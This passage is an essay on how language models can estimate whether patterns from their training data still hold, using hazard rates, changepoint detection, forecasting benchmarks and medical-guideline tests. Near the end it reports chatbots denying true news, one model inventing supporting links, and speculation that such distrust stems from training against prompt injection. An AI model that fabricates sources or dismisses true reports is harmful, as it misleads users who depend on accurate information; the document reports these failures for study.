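The freelance market also shows the risk of relying too heavily on causes. Before ChatGPT, the same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when they spent more time on it, so effort very probably caused tailoring. That causal link weakened when workers got another way to produce tailored text. The correlation between effort and a five-star job survived, although two minutes spent on an application can hardly cause a programming job to go well. More likely, both reflect how able or careful the worker is. The correlation outlasted the causal link because the new technology changed how people write proposals but not how able or careful they are.

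Some correlations of this kind have lasted for centuries. People have used falling barometers to predict storms since the seventeenth century, though the barometers don't cause the storms. The correlation has lasted because both depend on atmospheric conditions and nobody gains by tampering with barometers on a large scale.

Lucas's critique led economists to look for deeper mechanisms. As *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) explains, Lucas concluded that reliable policy advice needs models based on people's tastes, technology and limited resources. The post's title extends the critique to the models economists built in response. Lucas himself noted that technological change alters how firms turn inputs into output, so even these foundations can change.

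Hume argued that even if past experience shows that an object had a hidden power to produce some effect, this doesn't prove that the same power will be there the next time something looks the same. Knowing the mechanism narrows down what has to stay the same for a regularity to hold, but can't guarantee that it will.

### When the explanation is old too

A model learns a pattern and an explanation of what sustains it from the same training text. If that text is out of date about how banks lend, it may be equally out of date about why they lend that way, and asking the model for reasons might only produce a second outdated belief that supports the first.

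Norton considers a similar regress. A fact justifies an induction, but people learned that fact through other inductions, which other facts justify. He argues that science ordinarily works this way and that the chain may end harmlessly in plain experience, though he leaves open how it ends. For a language model, the chain can end more usefully in a fact that someone can check today.

The freelance proposals show how this can help. A model with a 2021 cutoff could have worked out that tailored proposals were informative because they took time to write. Even without knowing about ChatGPT, it could have known to check whether people could now produce such text quickly. By early 2023, any news search would have shown that they could. A search for whether tailored proposals still predicted good work would have found much less, since Galdin and Silbert's paper is dated November 2025. The old explanation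 was still useful because it pointed to a fact that was easier to check than the pattern itself.

Asking what keeps a regularity in place can give false reassurance when the most common explanation is wrong, as it was for the Phillips curve even in 1970. According to Lucas, all the leading forecasting models included a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and a language model trained on economics up to that year might well have described it as a basic feature of how economies work. But Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued in print that the trade-off depended on what people expected. A language model that considered the best competing explanation as well as the most common one could have found that expected inflation was the thing to check.

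## How should the chance of change enter an estimate?

A model often has to answer before anyone can check whether a pattern still holds. Suppose a bank approved 90% of mortgage applicants with a certain income and deposit during the period the training text describes, and a user with the same income and deposit asks about their chances a year and a half later. The model can adjust the 90% for the chance that the bank has changed its criteria, because repeating the figure would assume that the criteria have definitely stayed the same, and answering that nobody can know would ignore a lot of relevant information. The arithmetic is simple, although the numbers it needs can be hard to find.

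### From a hazard rate to an estimate

Suppose banks rewrite criteria like these about once every five years, and are as likely to do it at one time as at another. The hazard rate, written λ, is then 0.2 a year. The chance of a change in any one month is about 0.2/12, or 1.67%, so the old criteria have a 98.33% chance of lasting the month. To last a year and a half, they have to get through 18 such months in a row, and 0.9833 to the power of 18 is about 0.74. With shorter and shorter steps, the calculation becomes

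S = exp(−λt)

where t is the time elapsed, exp(x) means e raised to the power x, and S is the chance that the regularity still holds. Here S = exp(−0.2 × 1.5) = exp(−0.3) = 0.74.

The estimate weights two values by their chances:

estimate = S × (old value) + (1 − S) × (value expected if it broke)

If the model would expect a 50% approval rate under new criteria, this gives 0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.50 = 0.80.

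The second value, the fallback, deserves as much thought as λ. If lenders in general approve 70% of similar applicants, 0.70 is a better fallback and the estimate becomes 0.85. If banks that rewrite their criteria mostly make them stricter, the fallback might be 0.20 and the estimate 0.72. Using 50% to express ignorance can badly distort the estimate when the event is rare. For example, it would turn a loan default rate of 2% into an estimate of 14%.

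The time t should run from the effective cutoff. If that is a year earlier than the official one, t is 2.5 years instead of 1.5, S is 0.61 and the estimate falls to 0.74. A model that doesn't know today's date also has to allow for uncertainty in t. By the estimate given earlier, the gap between cutoff and request is between about 6 and 25 months in 80% of cases. S is 0.90 at 6 months and 0.66 at 25 months.

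An answer can also depend on several premises. If it depends on five, each with a 95% chance of still holding, and they fail independently, the chance that all five still hold is only 77%.

The 0.80 is an average over two situations, and the approval rate is probably not 80% in either. It is still the calibrated estimate for someone who can't tell which situation they are in. Averaging makes less sense for a yes-or-no rule, such as whether a tenant's objection needs a signature, because such a rule has no halfway version. In that case, S is the probability that the old rule is still in force.

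### When the hazard rate is uncertain

A model may estimate that banks change their criteria every five years on average but be unsure whether the true interval is two years or twenty. A Gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe this uncertainty, since it spreads probability over all positive values of λ, the yearly rate of change. Gamma(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/*b* and is roughly what someone should believe after seeing *a* breaks in *b* years.

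To get S, one averages exp(−λt) over all the possible values of λ:

S = ∫ exp(−λt) × [bᵃ λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ) / Γ(a)] dλ = (b / (b + t))ᵃ

The part in square brackets is the Gamma distribution, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying by exp(−λt) turns exp(−bλ) into exp(−(b + t)λ), so the integrand keeps the same form, with b + t in place of b. This leaves only the ratio of the two constants, which is the result on the right.

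With a = 1 and b = 5, the average hazard is still 0.2 a year, but S after a year and a half is 5/6.5 = 0.77 and the bank estimate is 0.81. The two methods diverge over longer periods:

| Years elapsed | S if λ is exactly 0.2 | S if λ follows Gamma(1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Uncertainty about the hazard rate λ raises the chance that a regularity survives for a long time, because λ might be very low. Over the year or two that usually separates a model's use from its training cutoff, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on the average hazard rate, so this uncertainty makes little difference.

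### What a long record is worth

The same formula shows how much a long record should raise confidence that a regularity will last. If the regularity has held for s years of observation, b becomes b + s. After 20 unbroken years, Gamma(1, 5) becomes Gamma(1, 25), the average hazard drops from 0.2 to 0.04, and the chance of lasting another year and a half rises from 0.77 to 0.94.

The longer a regularity has held, the longer it tends to keep holding, which is known as the Lindy effect. This can happen without any regularity becoming sturdier, because the fragile ones tend to fail first. For example, a set of 100 rules that look alike might contain 50 fragile ones (λ = 0.5 per year) and 50 durable ones (λ = 0.02 per year), with an average hazard of 0.26. After five years, about 4 fragile rules and 45 durable ones remain, and their average hazard is 0.06, although no rule's hazard has changed.

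Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, found it almost everywhere in a study of how long single recorded facts last. The study fits a Weibull curve,

S = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

where τ sets the time scale and κ shows how the hazard changes with age. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant, below 1 it falls as the fact gets older, and above 1 it rises. In the edit histories of 107 Wikipedia articles, a group made up largely of opening sentences had κ = 0.35 and τ = 181 days. By that curve, a new opening sentence has a 28% chance of lasting a year, but one that has already lasted a year has a 70% chance of lasting a second. κ was below 1 in all six of the Wikipedia groups for which Karhade reports it, and in nine of ten groups of records from a program that simulates patients.

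The individual values of κ are less reliable than this near-unanimity suggests. Karhade also ran the method on artificial data with known values, and for two of the four groups the fit put κ on the wrong side of 1. In one of them the hazard rose with age (κ = 1.2), but the fit gave 0.90. Pooling items with different hazards can produce this error, just as it made the mixture of fragile and durable rules seem to get safer. The error matters little to someone who knows only which group an item belongs to, but it would mislead anyone who used the curve to describe how a particular rule ages.

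A regularity that has held for a long time can also be more likely to end, because some things end on a schedule. A temporary tax relief is much more likely to end in its final month than in its first. In the simulated records, chemotherapy drugs were the only group with a rising hazard (κ = 1.48). Karhade attributes this to their fixed treatment schedules, though the group contained only 64 records.

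A model can also overestimate how long a regularity has lasted by counting years that its evidence doesn't cover. If most of the pages that repeat a medical recommendation date from before 2015, they show only that it survived until about 2015. A model that counts every year up to its cutoff will add a decade in which the recommendation may have changed. A record built up under one set of conditions is also weak evidence about the hazard after those conditions change, which is why the estimates for open mathematical problems went wrong in 2026.

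### Gradual drift

Other regularities move a little all the time instead of breaking. Suppose a survey taken at the cutoff found that 60% of adults in a country held some view, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3 points. Suppose too that opinion moves by about 2 points in a typical year, up or down, and that one year's movement is no guide to the next year's. Statisticians call this a random walk. Because the movements partly cancel out, it is their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) that add up:

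variance after t years = 3² + 2² × t

After a year and a half the variance is 9 + 6 = 15, so the standard error is 3.9 points. The best guess is still 60%, but the range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time has widened from about 54–66% to 52–68%. After ten years the standard error would be 7 points.

Yearly drift can be estimated from repeated surveys if sampling error is subtracted first. Suppose surveys four years apart, each with a standard error of 3 points, typically differ by 5.8 points. The variance of those differences is about 34. Sampling error in the two surveys accounts for 9 + 9 = 18, which leaves 16 for four years of real change, or 4 per year. The yearly drift is the square root of 4, or 2 points. Without the subtraction, it would appear to be 2.9 points.

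The benchmark scores discussed earlier give some support for keeping the last value as the best guess, since reusing the latest score predicted the next one better than extending a line through the past ones. But a random walk assumes that movements partly cancel, which is a strong assumption. If opinion moves 2 points a year in the same direction for ten years, the old figure is off by 20 points, whereas with a random walk it would typically be off by about 6. In the Bangladeshi surveys described earlier, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell by 31 points in 22 years. A random walk with 2-point yearly steps would typically move about 9 points in that time, and would very rarely move 31. Either opinion on that question moves much faster than 2 points a year or it kept moving the same way.

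Drift and breaks can also occur together. Adding a 5% chance of a sudden 20-point shift in an unknown direction to the first example raises the variance from 15 to 35 and the standard error from 3.9 to 5.9 points. The old number will usually be off by a few points and occasionally by about 20, a pattern that the standard error alone doesn't show.

### Where a hazard rate comes from

The basic estimate of λ is the number of breaks divided by the total time observed. If someone follows ten lenders for six years each and sees 12 changes of criteria, λ is 12/60 = 0.2 a year. The 60 years have to include the lenders that changed nothing, because leaving out cases that haven't broken yet makes the estimate too high.

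Choosing the reference class, the set of cases to count, is harder. For the mortgage applicant it could be all lending rules, mortgage rules, or this bank's mortgage rules in years when interest rates were rising. A narrow class resembles the case better but contains fewer examples. The choice can change the answer by a factor of ten. In the collection of Cochrane questions described earlier, questions with a changed verdict make up 33% of those that Cochrane reviewed more than once, but only 3% of the whole collection. The first figure is probably too high for a typical question, because Cochrane tends to return to a subject when new research has appeared. The second is too low, because nobody has checked whether the verdicts on questions reviewed only once still stand.

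An estimate can use both classes, with the broad one supplying the Gamma distribution and the narrow one updating it. Suppose lenders in general changed their criteria twice in ten years of observation, which gives Gamma(2, 10) and a mean of 0.2 a year. If this bank changed its own criteria three times in five years, adding the changes and the years gives Gamma(5, 15) and a hazard of 0.33 a year. This lies between the general rate and the bank's own rate of 0.6, and it moves closer to the bank's rate as the bank provides more years of data.

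Past revision rates are an obvious source for the count, but they can reflect when somebody updated a list instead of when the world changed. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős, went from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. Treating the 111 changes as a solving rate would overstate the rate for that period and understate it for the years before. Guidelines have the same problem, because they are often updated long after practice has changed.

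A system can also learn a separate rate of change for each kind of knowledge. Karhade does this by measuring how often new observations of something arrive and how much its value changes between them. In the Wikipedia data, the median lifetime was 43 days for opening sentences and about ten years for entries in articles' fact boxes. These lifetimes measure how long the text lasted, and editors can rewrite a sentence that is still true, so the rates overstate how quickly the facts themselves change.

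The study also shows that applying one decay rate to everything can work worse than ignoring age. Karhade's example is a cancer patient whose record contains a genetic mutation found in 2021, which is still present, and a treatment begun in 2023, which doctors have since replaced. A single rate marks down the mutation more than the treatment because it is older. On artificial data, Karhade scored search results by how highly they ranked the facts that were current at the time of the query, with 1 as a perfect score. Ignoring age scored 0.274 and a single rate scored 0.015. Rates learned for each kind of knowledge, setting and individual scored 0.260, which recovered most of the loss but was no better than ignoring age. These learned rates did slightly better than ignoring age on the share of current facts among the top five results (26.3% against 25.3%).

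### The open problems of 2026

Famous mathematical problems provide an unusually clear test of these methods because people have kept records of them for centuries. A well-known open problem will almost certainly still be open next year, and a model relies on this regularity whenever it tells a student that nobody knows the answer to a particular problem.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long conjectures stay open, using those mentioned on Wikipedia. The Kaplan–Meier method it uses includes unsolved conjectures by counting the years each has stayed open so far. The results fit an exponential curve closely, with a half-life of 117 years. Half of the conjectures remain open when exp(−λt) = 0.5, so the resolution rate λ is 0.693/117, or about 0.006 a year. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) reproduces similar records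 with a model in which λ is 0.01.

The hazard rate for open problems then jumped. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a full year. The 32 included the Riemann hypothesis and were resolved during a wave of results from AI systems and from people using them heavily.

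| Basis for the hazard rate | λ per year | Chance that a problem stays open for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia conjectures (Bergal) | 0.006 | 99.7% |
| Time-to-proof model | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Best earlier year on djbinder's count | 0.04 | 98% |
| The six months themselves | 0.77 | 68% |

A model that took the record year as its normal rate would have been more cautious than either historical estimate, but it would still have underestimated the actual hazard by a factor of about 19. The rate from the Wikipedia conjectures was too low by a factor of about 130.

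The reliability of the 68% figure depends on how djbinder compiled the list, which ranks problems by how often papers mention them. This ranking favors famous problems, which AI companies have the most reason to attempt. If it also counts papers written after a problem was solved, the solution itself could have lifted the problem into the top 100. The list may also include problems that mathematicians had solved before 2026, in which case fewer than 100 were open when the six months began. If 20 were already solved, for example, then 32 of the remaining 80 were solved during those months and only 60% stayed open.

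Other lists give smaller shares. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released 372 results in October 2026. The paper also compares the results with ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by how important language models judge them to be.

| List | Resolved or partly resolved | Share |
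|---|---|---|
| 100 problems that papers mention most | 32, by anyone, in six months | 32% |
| 500 problems that language models judge most important | 90, in OpenAI's release | 18% |
| About 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed to its model | 372, in the same release | 9% |

About 63% of the 372 results settle their problem completely, and counting only those would bring the last share down to 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45%, so even one company's figures vary widely with the problems it chooses. The last two rows also count a single company's release instead of everything that happened in a period, so they can't be converted into a yearly hazard. But the jump doesn't depend on djbinder's list. At the record rate of four in a hundred a year, mathematicians would have needed about a year and a half to resolve 6% of a list, and at Bergal's rate about ten years.

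Anyone who counted the solved problems in the current edition of ProofAtlas's ranking would miss the jump. ProofAtlas keeps resolved problems with the earlier editions, and the current one, dated October 6, 2026, marks all 500 of its entries as open in some form or awaiting review. To measure a hazard, one has to fix the list at the start of the period and follow every item on it.

A Gamma distribution would have helped very little. Gamma(1, 25) has a mean of 0.04 and gives the same 98%, because only the average hazard matters over a period as short as six months. The earlier formulas also treat the problems as independent. At 2% each, one would expect two solutions among 100 problems, and more than seven only about once in a thousand tries. The 32 solutions came together because one cause, much more capable AI, affected all the problems at once.

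A better estimate includes the possibility that the hazard has already jumped. Suppose a forecaster in the spring of 2026 gave a 20% chance to a jump of the size that occurred. The chance that a given problem would stay open for six months would then be 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 68% = 92%. For the whole list, the forecast would be an 80% chance of about two solutions and a 20% chance of about 32. The average is eight, but the forecaster should consider eight solutions unlikely.

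The 20% is easy to write down in hindsight, but there were reasons at the time for a figure well above zero. As djbinder recalls, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in the summer of 2025. The historical rates came from a time when only people worked on these problems, and that time was visibly ending. Olympiad problems are far easier than the Riemann hypothesis, and I doubt a reasonable forecaster would have gone as high as 50%. But a model asked for the odds could at least have noticed that every year in its data came before the change.

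We can't simply carry the new rate forward either. At 0.77 a year, about 46 of the remaining 68 problems would still be open after another six months. The easier problems were probably solved first, which would make the true number higher, while better AI systems would make it lower.

All this concerns which problems are open. A proved theorem stays proved, as djbinder points out, so mathematics contains some of the most durable knowledge but also a base rate that collapsed within months. A single hazard rate for the whole field would have been useless for both.

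### Is this invented precision?

A skeptic can fairly object that nobody measured the 0.2 in the bank example. A model that writes "λ = 0.2, so the chance is 80%" presents a guess as a calculation, and a reader may trust it more than a plain "probably". The open problems seem to strengthen the objection, since the curve fit the historical data closely and the forecast was still off by a factor of over a hundred.

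A model that declines to choose a hazard rate and repeats the old 90% has still assumed a rate of zero, which is also a guess and in this case a worse one. The guess matters only as much as it changes the result. For the bank, halving λ to 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.84, and doubling it to 0.4 gives 0.72. If all we know is that λ is somewhere in that range, the approval rate should be between about 70% and 85%. That range is too wide to justify the second decimal place in "0.80", but it does support an estimate below 90%.

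Running the calculation backwards can also help. Suppose the applicant would pay for a property survey only if the chance of approval were at least 75%. With a fallback of 50%, the estimate stays above 75% as long as S is above 0.625, which over a year and a half means a λ below 0.31. The applicant then only needs to know whether banks change such criteria more often than about once every three years. People can often answer that, or look it up, even if they couldn't defend an exact rate.

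I think the objection is right when plausible reference classes disagree by orders of magnitude. Before the summer of 2026, a forecaster could have defended any figure from 0.006 to perhaps 0.5 for famous open problems, depending on how seriously they took recent progress in AI. Blending these into one figure produces a moderate-looking number and obscures the most important fact, that the answer depends on whether a particular change has happened. Giving the two scenarios separately, each with its own rate, is more informative than giving their average, and searching for recent results helps more than refining λ.

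## How should a model revise when it meets signs of change?

A hazard rate describes a whole class of regularities, but a search result or a remark from the user can provide evidence about a particular one. In the bank example, a 26% chance that the lending criteria had changed within a year and a half gave an estimated approval rate of 80%. Suppose the user now mentions that last week the bank turned down a colleague with the same income and deposit.

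The bank used to reject 10% of such applicants, and the model would expect it to reject 50% under new criteria. The rejection is therefore five times likelier if the criteria have changed. Bayes' theorem multiplies the old odds of a change by this factor, the likelihood ratio:

(0.26 / 0.74) × 5 = 1.76

Odds of 1.76 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64%. The estimated approval rate becomes 0.36 × 0.90 + 0.64 × 0.50, which is coincidentally also about 64%. If the bank had accepted the colleague, the chance of a change would have fallen only from 26% to 16%, because acceptances are common under either set of criteria.

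### When evidence keeps arriving

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, worked out how to do this with a stream of observations. Their method tracks the run length, meaning the time since the last change. It keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all whenever a new observation arrives:

1. For each run length, calculate how likely the new observation was, using only the data from that run.
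2. Multiply the probability of each run length by that likelihood.
3. Move a share of each result, equal to the hazard rate for one step, to a run length of zero. This share stands for the possibility that a change has just happened. The rest moves to a run length one step longer.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and forecast the next observation by averaging the forecasts for all the run lengths.

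Suppose the bank decides one such application a month and changes its criteria about once in 60 months. Its long record gives a 90% approval rate. After a change, the method treats every approval rate as equally likely, so its forecast for a new run is (approvals + 1) / (decisions + 2). The bank then rejects three applicants in a row:

| Rejections so far | Chance of a change by the latest decision | Forecast approval rate for next month |
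|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89% |
| 1 | 8% | 85% |
| 2 | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 83% | 33% |

If the bank had approved the second applicant, the chance of a change would have dropped back to 4%. Several odd results in a row quickly outweigh a long record, but the effect of a single one fades when normal results follow.

One rejection gives 8% here but gave 64% in the first example, although the likelihood ratio is five in both. The results differ because the monthly forecaster had seen the old criteria applied a month earlier, while the language model had seen nothing for a year and a half. A model long past its cutoff should therefore revise its estimate more in response to the same evidence than someone who has been following the subject.

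Adams and MacKay tried the method on stock returns from the Watergate years, a century of British coal-mining disasters and measurements from the drilling of a well. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the rock changed. The forecasts became less certain right after each drop because they were based on very few measurements. The method assumes that data from before a change are no help in predicting what comes after. This assumption is often too strict, since a bank with new criteria still considers income, but it guards against averaging the old 90% into the new rate.

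A language model's evidence is mostly text of uneven quality, so the method is more useful to it as a standard for how much a sign of change should shift an estimate. People often deviate from that standard in a predictable way.

### Where people react too little or too much

In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. A decade later, Xerox saw Japanese manufacturers move to X-ray methods of making chips and shifted resources to follow, but the industry as a whole did not make the switch. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give Schwinn as an example of under-reaction and Xerox as an example of over-reaction, then test both tendencies in the laboratory.

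Their first experiment had 40 participants, who watched a computer draw red and blue balls, ten in each round. The computer started with a mostly red urn, but before any draw it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw. They also knew how much more likely the blue urn was than the red urn to produce a blue ball (1.5, 3 or 9 times). After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

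The right answer depends heavily on how common switches are and how different the urns are. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If the chance of a switch is 5% per draw and blue is 1.5 times as likely after a switch, the probability that a switch has happened is 17%. If the chance is 20% per draw and blue is 9 times as likely, the probability is 96%. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) also uses this example but prints 92% for the second case, which is the value for a 10% chance of switching.

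Participants responded mainly to the balls and adjusted too little for the background figures, which Massey and Wu call system neglect. Their fitted model implies that participants treated a ball that was 1.5 times as likely after a switch as if it were 2.1 times as likely, and one that was 9 times as likely as if it were 5.6 times as likely. They also treated a 2% chance of switching as about 1.7 times its real size and a 20% chance as half its real size. The result is relative over-reaction when change is rare and signals are noisy, and under-reaction when change is common and signals are reliable. The over-reaction is less visible in the raw answers, where the typical revision after a blue ball was too small in 11 of the 12 combinations.

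Li and colleagues gave 240 students 20 rounds each with a single combination and told them the truth after every round, but this practice weakened the pattern only modestly. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found something similar when people forecast sales from past figures.

A bank's notice of new lending criteria is a reliable signal about a rule that changes often, so people would tend to revise too little after reading it. A forum post giving a new melting point for bismuth is a poor signal about something that doesn't change, so people would tend to give it too much weight. Language models learn from what people write, so they may share these tendencies, but the urn experiments can't show that they do.

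### Four agents and a jump in inflation

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how models revised their estimates in real time. In their benchmark, LiveMacroEval, models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour until the official release. Estimating an indicator early means deciding whether a recent pattern still holds, such as inflation staying close to last month's rate.

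Annual inflation was 2.4% in February 2026. In March, the price of gasoline rose 21% and annual inflation reached 3.3%, a figure released on April 10.

| Model | Median estimate, April 2–7 | Spread of the middle half of estimates | Last estimate before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 0.40 points | 3.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 0.25 points | 3.42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 0.10 points | 3.20% |
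| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 0.05 points | 2.70% |

Qwen3-80B's answers varied the least, but its final answer was the least accurate. Its estimates were close to core inflation, which excludes food and energy and was 2.6%. A user who asked it the same question several times to gauge its confidence would have found almost perfect agreement on a number that was 0.6 points too low.

GPT-5's final estimate was exactly right, but its earlier estimates were erratic. It lost money in simulated hourly bets on the March figure because it kept returning to an estimate of 2.4%. Its estimates rose from about 2.7% to about 3% on April 8, when a report showed falling gasoline stocks and the Federal Reserve published minutes containing warnings of higher inflation. Zhao and colleagues link the revision to these two documents, which is plausible but unproven because they did not record what each agent searched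 for or read. The stocks had also fallen only slightly more than analysts expected (1.59 million barrels against 1.40 million), which seems a weak reason for so large a revision.

Qwen3-235B made the opposite error a month earlier. When oil prices jumped in early March, it raised its estimate for February, although the jump came too late to affect February's prices. It responded to a real change but applied it to the wrong period, much like the models that applied a new German rule to an old case. On unemployment, the same model kept to 3.9% for two months while the official rate was 4.3–4.4%, so under-reaction and over-reaction are evidently not fixed traits of a model.

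The four agents also shared some errors. When an indicator suddenly reversed direction, they all stayed too close to the earlier trend:

| Monthly change | Official figure | Economists' consensus | The four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods orders, February | −1.4% | −1.2% | −0.50% to +0.89% |
| Industrial production, March | −0.5% | +0.1% | +0.15% to +0.30% |
| Retail sales, March | +1.7% | +1.4% | +0.40% to +0.60% |

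The economists also missed the fall in industrial production, so signs of it may have been hard to find. They came close on the other two, which suggests that usable signs of those existed. Agreement among several models adds little evidence when all of them are biased toward the same past pattern.

### How far to move

Zhao and colleagues also derive a rule for how far a forecaster should depart from a default, which in their case is the economists' consensus. Let κ be the size of the forecaster's departures relative to the departures that really occur, and φ the correlation between the two. The squared error, compared with that of someone who always repeats the default, is

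1 + κ² − 2κφ

This is below 1 only if κ is less than 2φ, and it is lowest when κ equals φ. With a correlation of 0.3, the best departures are 30% as large as the real ones, and a forecaster whose departures are more than 60% as large would do better to keep the default. The same algebra applies when the default is an old base rate. A model that can often tell that something has changed, but not in which direction, gains nothing by moving its central estimate, though it should be less certain of that estimate.

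In a later test in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone departed too far from the consensus and got the direction right only 38% of the time. The same model did better as a team of three copies, with one researching each figure, another checking it independently and a third reconciling the two. The team's departures were about a quarter as large, it got the direction right 54% of the time, and it slightly beat the consensus on a measure of anticipating surprises. The test covered only about a month of releases. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reconciling two separate estimates shrinks the departure because the result falls between them.

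### Recognizing a change without applying it fully

A model can acknowledge that a rule has changed and still give advice that partly follows the old one. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revisions to medical guidelines. They gave each model the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline, so it didn't need to remember or search for anything. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer acknowledged the revision, was clinically correct, and included everything important in the new guidance.

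| Model | Recognized the revision | Clinically correct | Fully applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

All 14 models recognized changes more often than they fully applied them. The gap was 20.1 points in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and as much as 37.4 in the weakest case. Larger models did better overall, but the gap hardly narrowed with size within a model family. It was especially wide when a new recommendation replaced an old one. Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of these replacements but fully applied 41.1%.

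Most of the gap has causes other than outdated advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, and common faults included omitting a detail or a condition. Answers were also less likely to apply the new recommendation fully when it was long, as one would expect if models sometimes summarize incompletely. But two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers found that 61 of the 144 incomplete ones were clinically wrong.

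Outdated content appeared most often when a revision adjusted an existing recommendation. It was in 10.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers when the strength or certainty of the advice had changed, compared with 3.0% when the guideline had added something new. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the overall rate of outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of answers that fully applied the revised guideline rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance.

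A model probably has to rework its conclusions after a change, as well as acknowledge the change. Suppose it reads that a bank now lends at most 4 times salary, down from 4.5. A user who earns 50,000 wants to borrow 215,000, which is under the old limit of 225,000 but over the new one of 200,000. The model could report the new limit correctly and still tell the user they should have no trouble, because it reached that conclusion from the old limit and never recalculated.

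### When models reject true news

Some models don't recognize the change at all. In early January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, the magazine Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, along with the search service Perplexity. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed sensational headlines and social media for the confusion. Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Gemini got it right. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes a denial that presented old knowledge as current, calling Maduro president "as of late 2025".

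Two days later, Republic World (2026) found that Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT now cited news reports of it but treated them as speculative. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, describes a chatbot still denying the capture in the spring, though one user's account is weak evidence.

American forces very rarely capture foreign presidents, and most dramatic claims of this sort are rumors. Both regularities still hold, and they justify a low starting probability. The mistake in these failures was to treat the model's lack of memory of the event as further evidence against it. A model has no memory of anything after its cutoff, whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the missing memory should not lower the probability.

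Strong reports can make even a very unlikely event probable. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a particular president will be captured within a year. An anonymous post that is three times likelier to appear if the capture happened than if it didn't raises the probability to 0.3%. Reports from several news agencies with their own correspondents might be 100,000 times likelier, which raises it to 99%. These numbers are invented, but a model that treats both kinds of report the same is ignoring most of the available information.

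Gemini 3 rejected the date itself. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had trained on data through 2024, and in an early test without internet access it accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery for telling it the year was 2025. It accepted the date once it could go online. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model's reasoning treated a nonfiction newsletter about events in 2025 as a "purely fictional scenario". A model in ordinary use should expect to see text dated a year after its cutoff, so the date was not evidence of fiction.

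One commenter on a related post, *Gemini's hypothetical present*, guesses that the habit comes from training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Attackers often use it to try to make a model believe odd things about its situation. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the behavior.

Access to current information seems to matter a lot. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool reports that the model invented links to support statements about a recent war, and replied that 2026 had not happened yet. The same user got working, current links from the ordinary Gemini website. None of these accounts tests the models released in the autumn of 2026, so we don't yet know whether those models still reject true news. OpenAI inserts the date into every request, which should at least make disputes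 about the year rarer.

### When models believe false reports

It would be worse for a model to believe whatever it reads, even though doing so would avoid all of these errors. *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide) describes a search assistant that stated an invented death as fact. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims then circulating online, and some models repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published its corrections.

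Results were better in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines or the AI summaries above search results.

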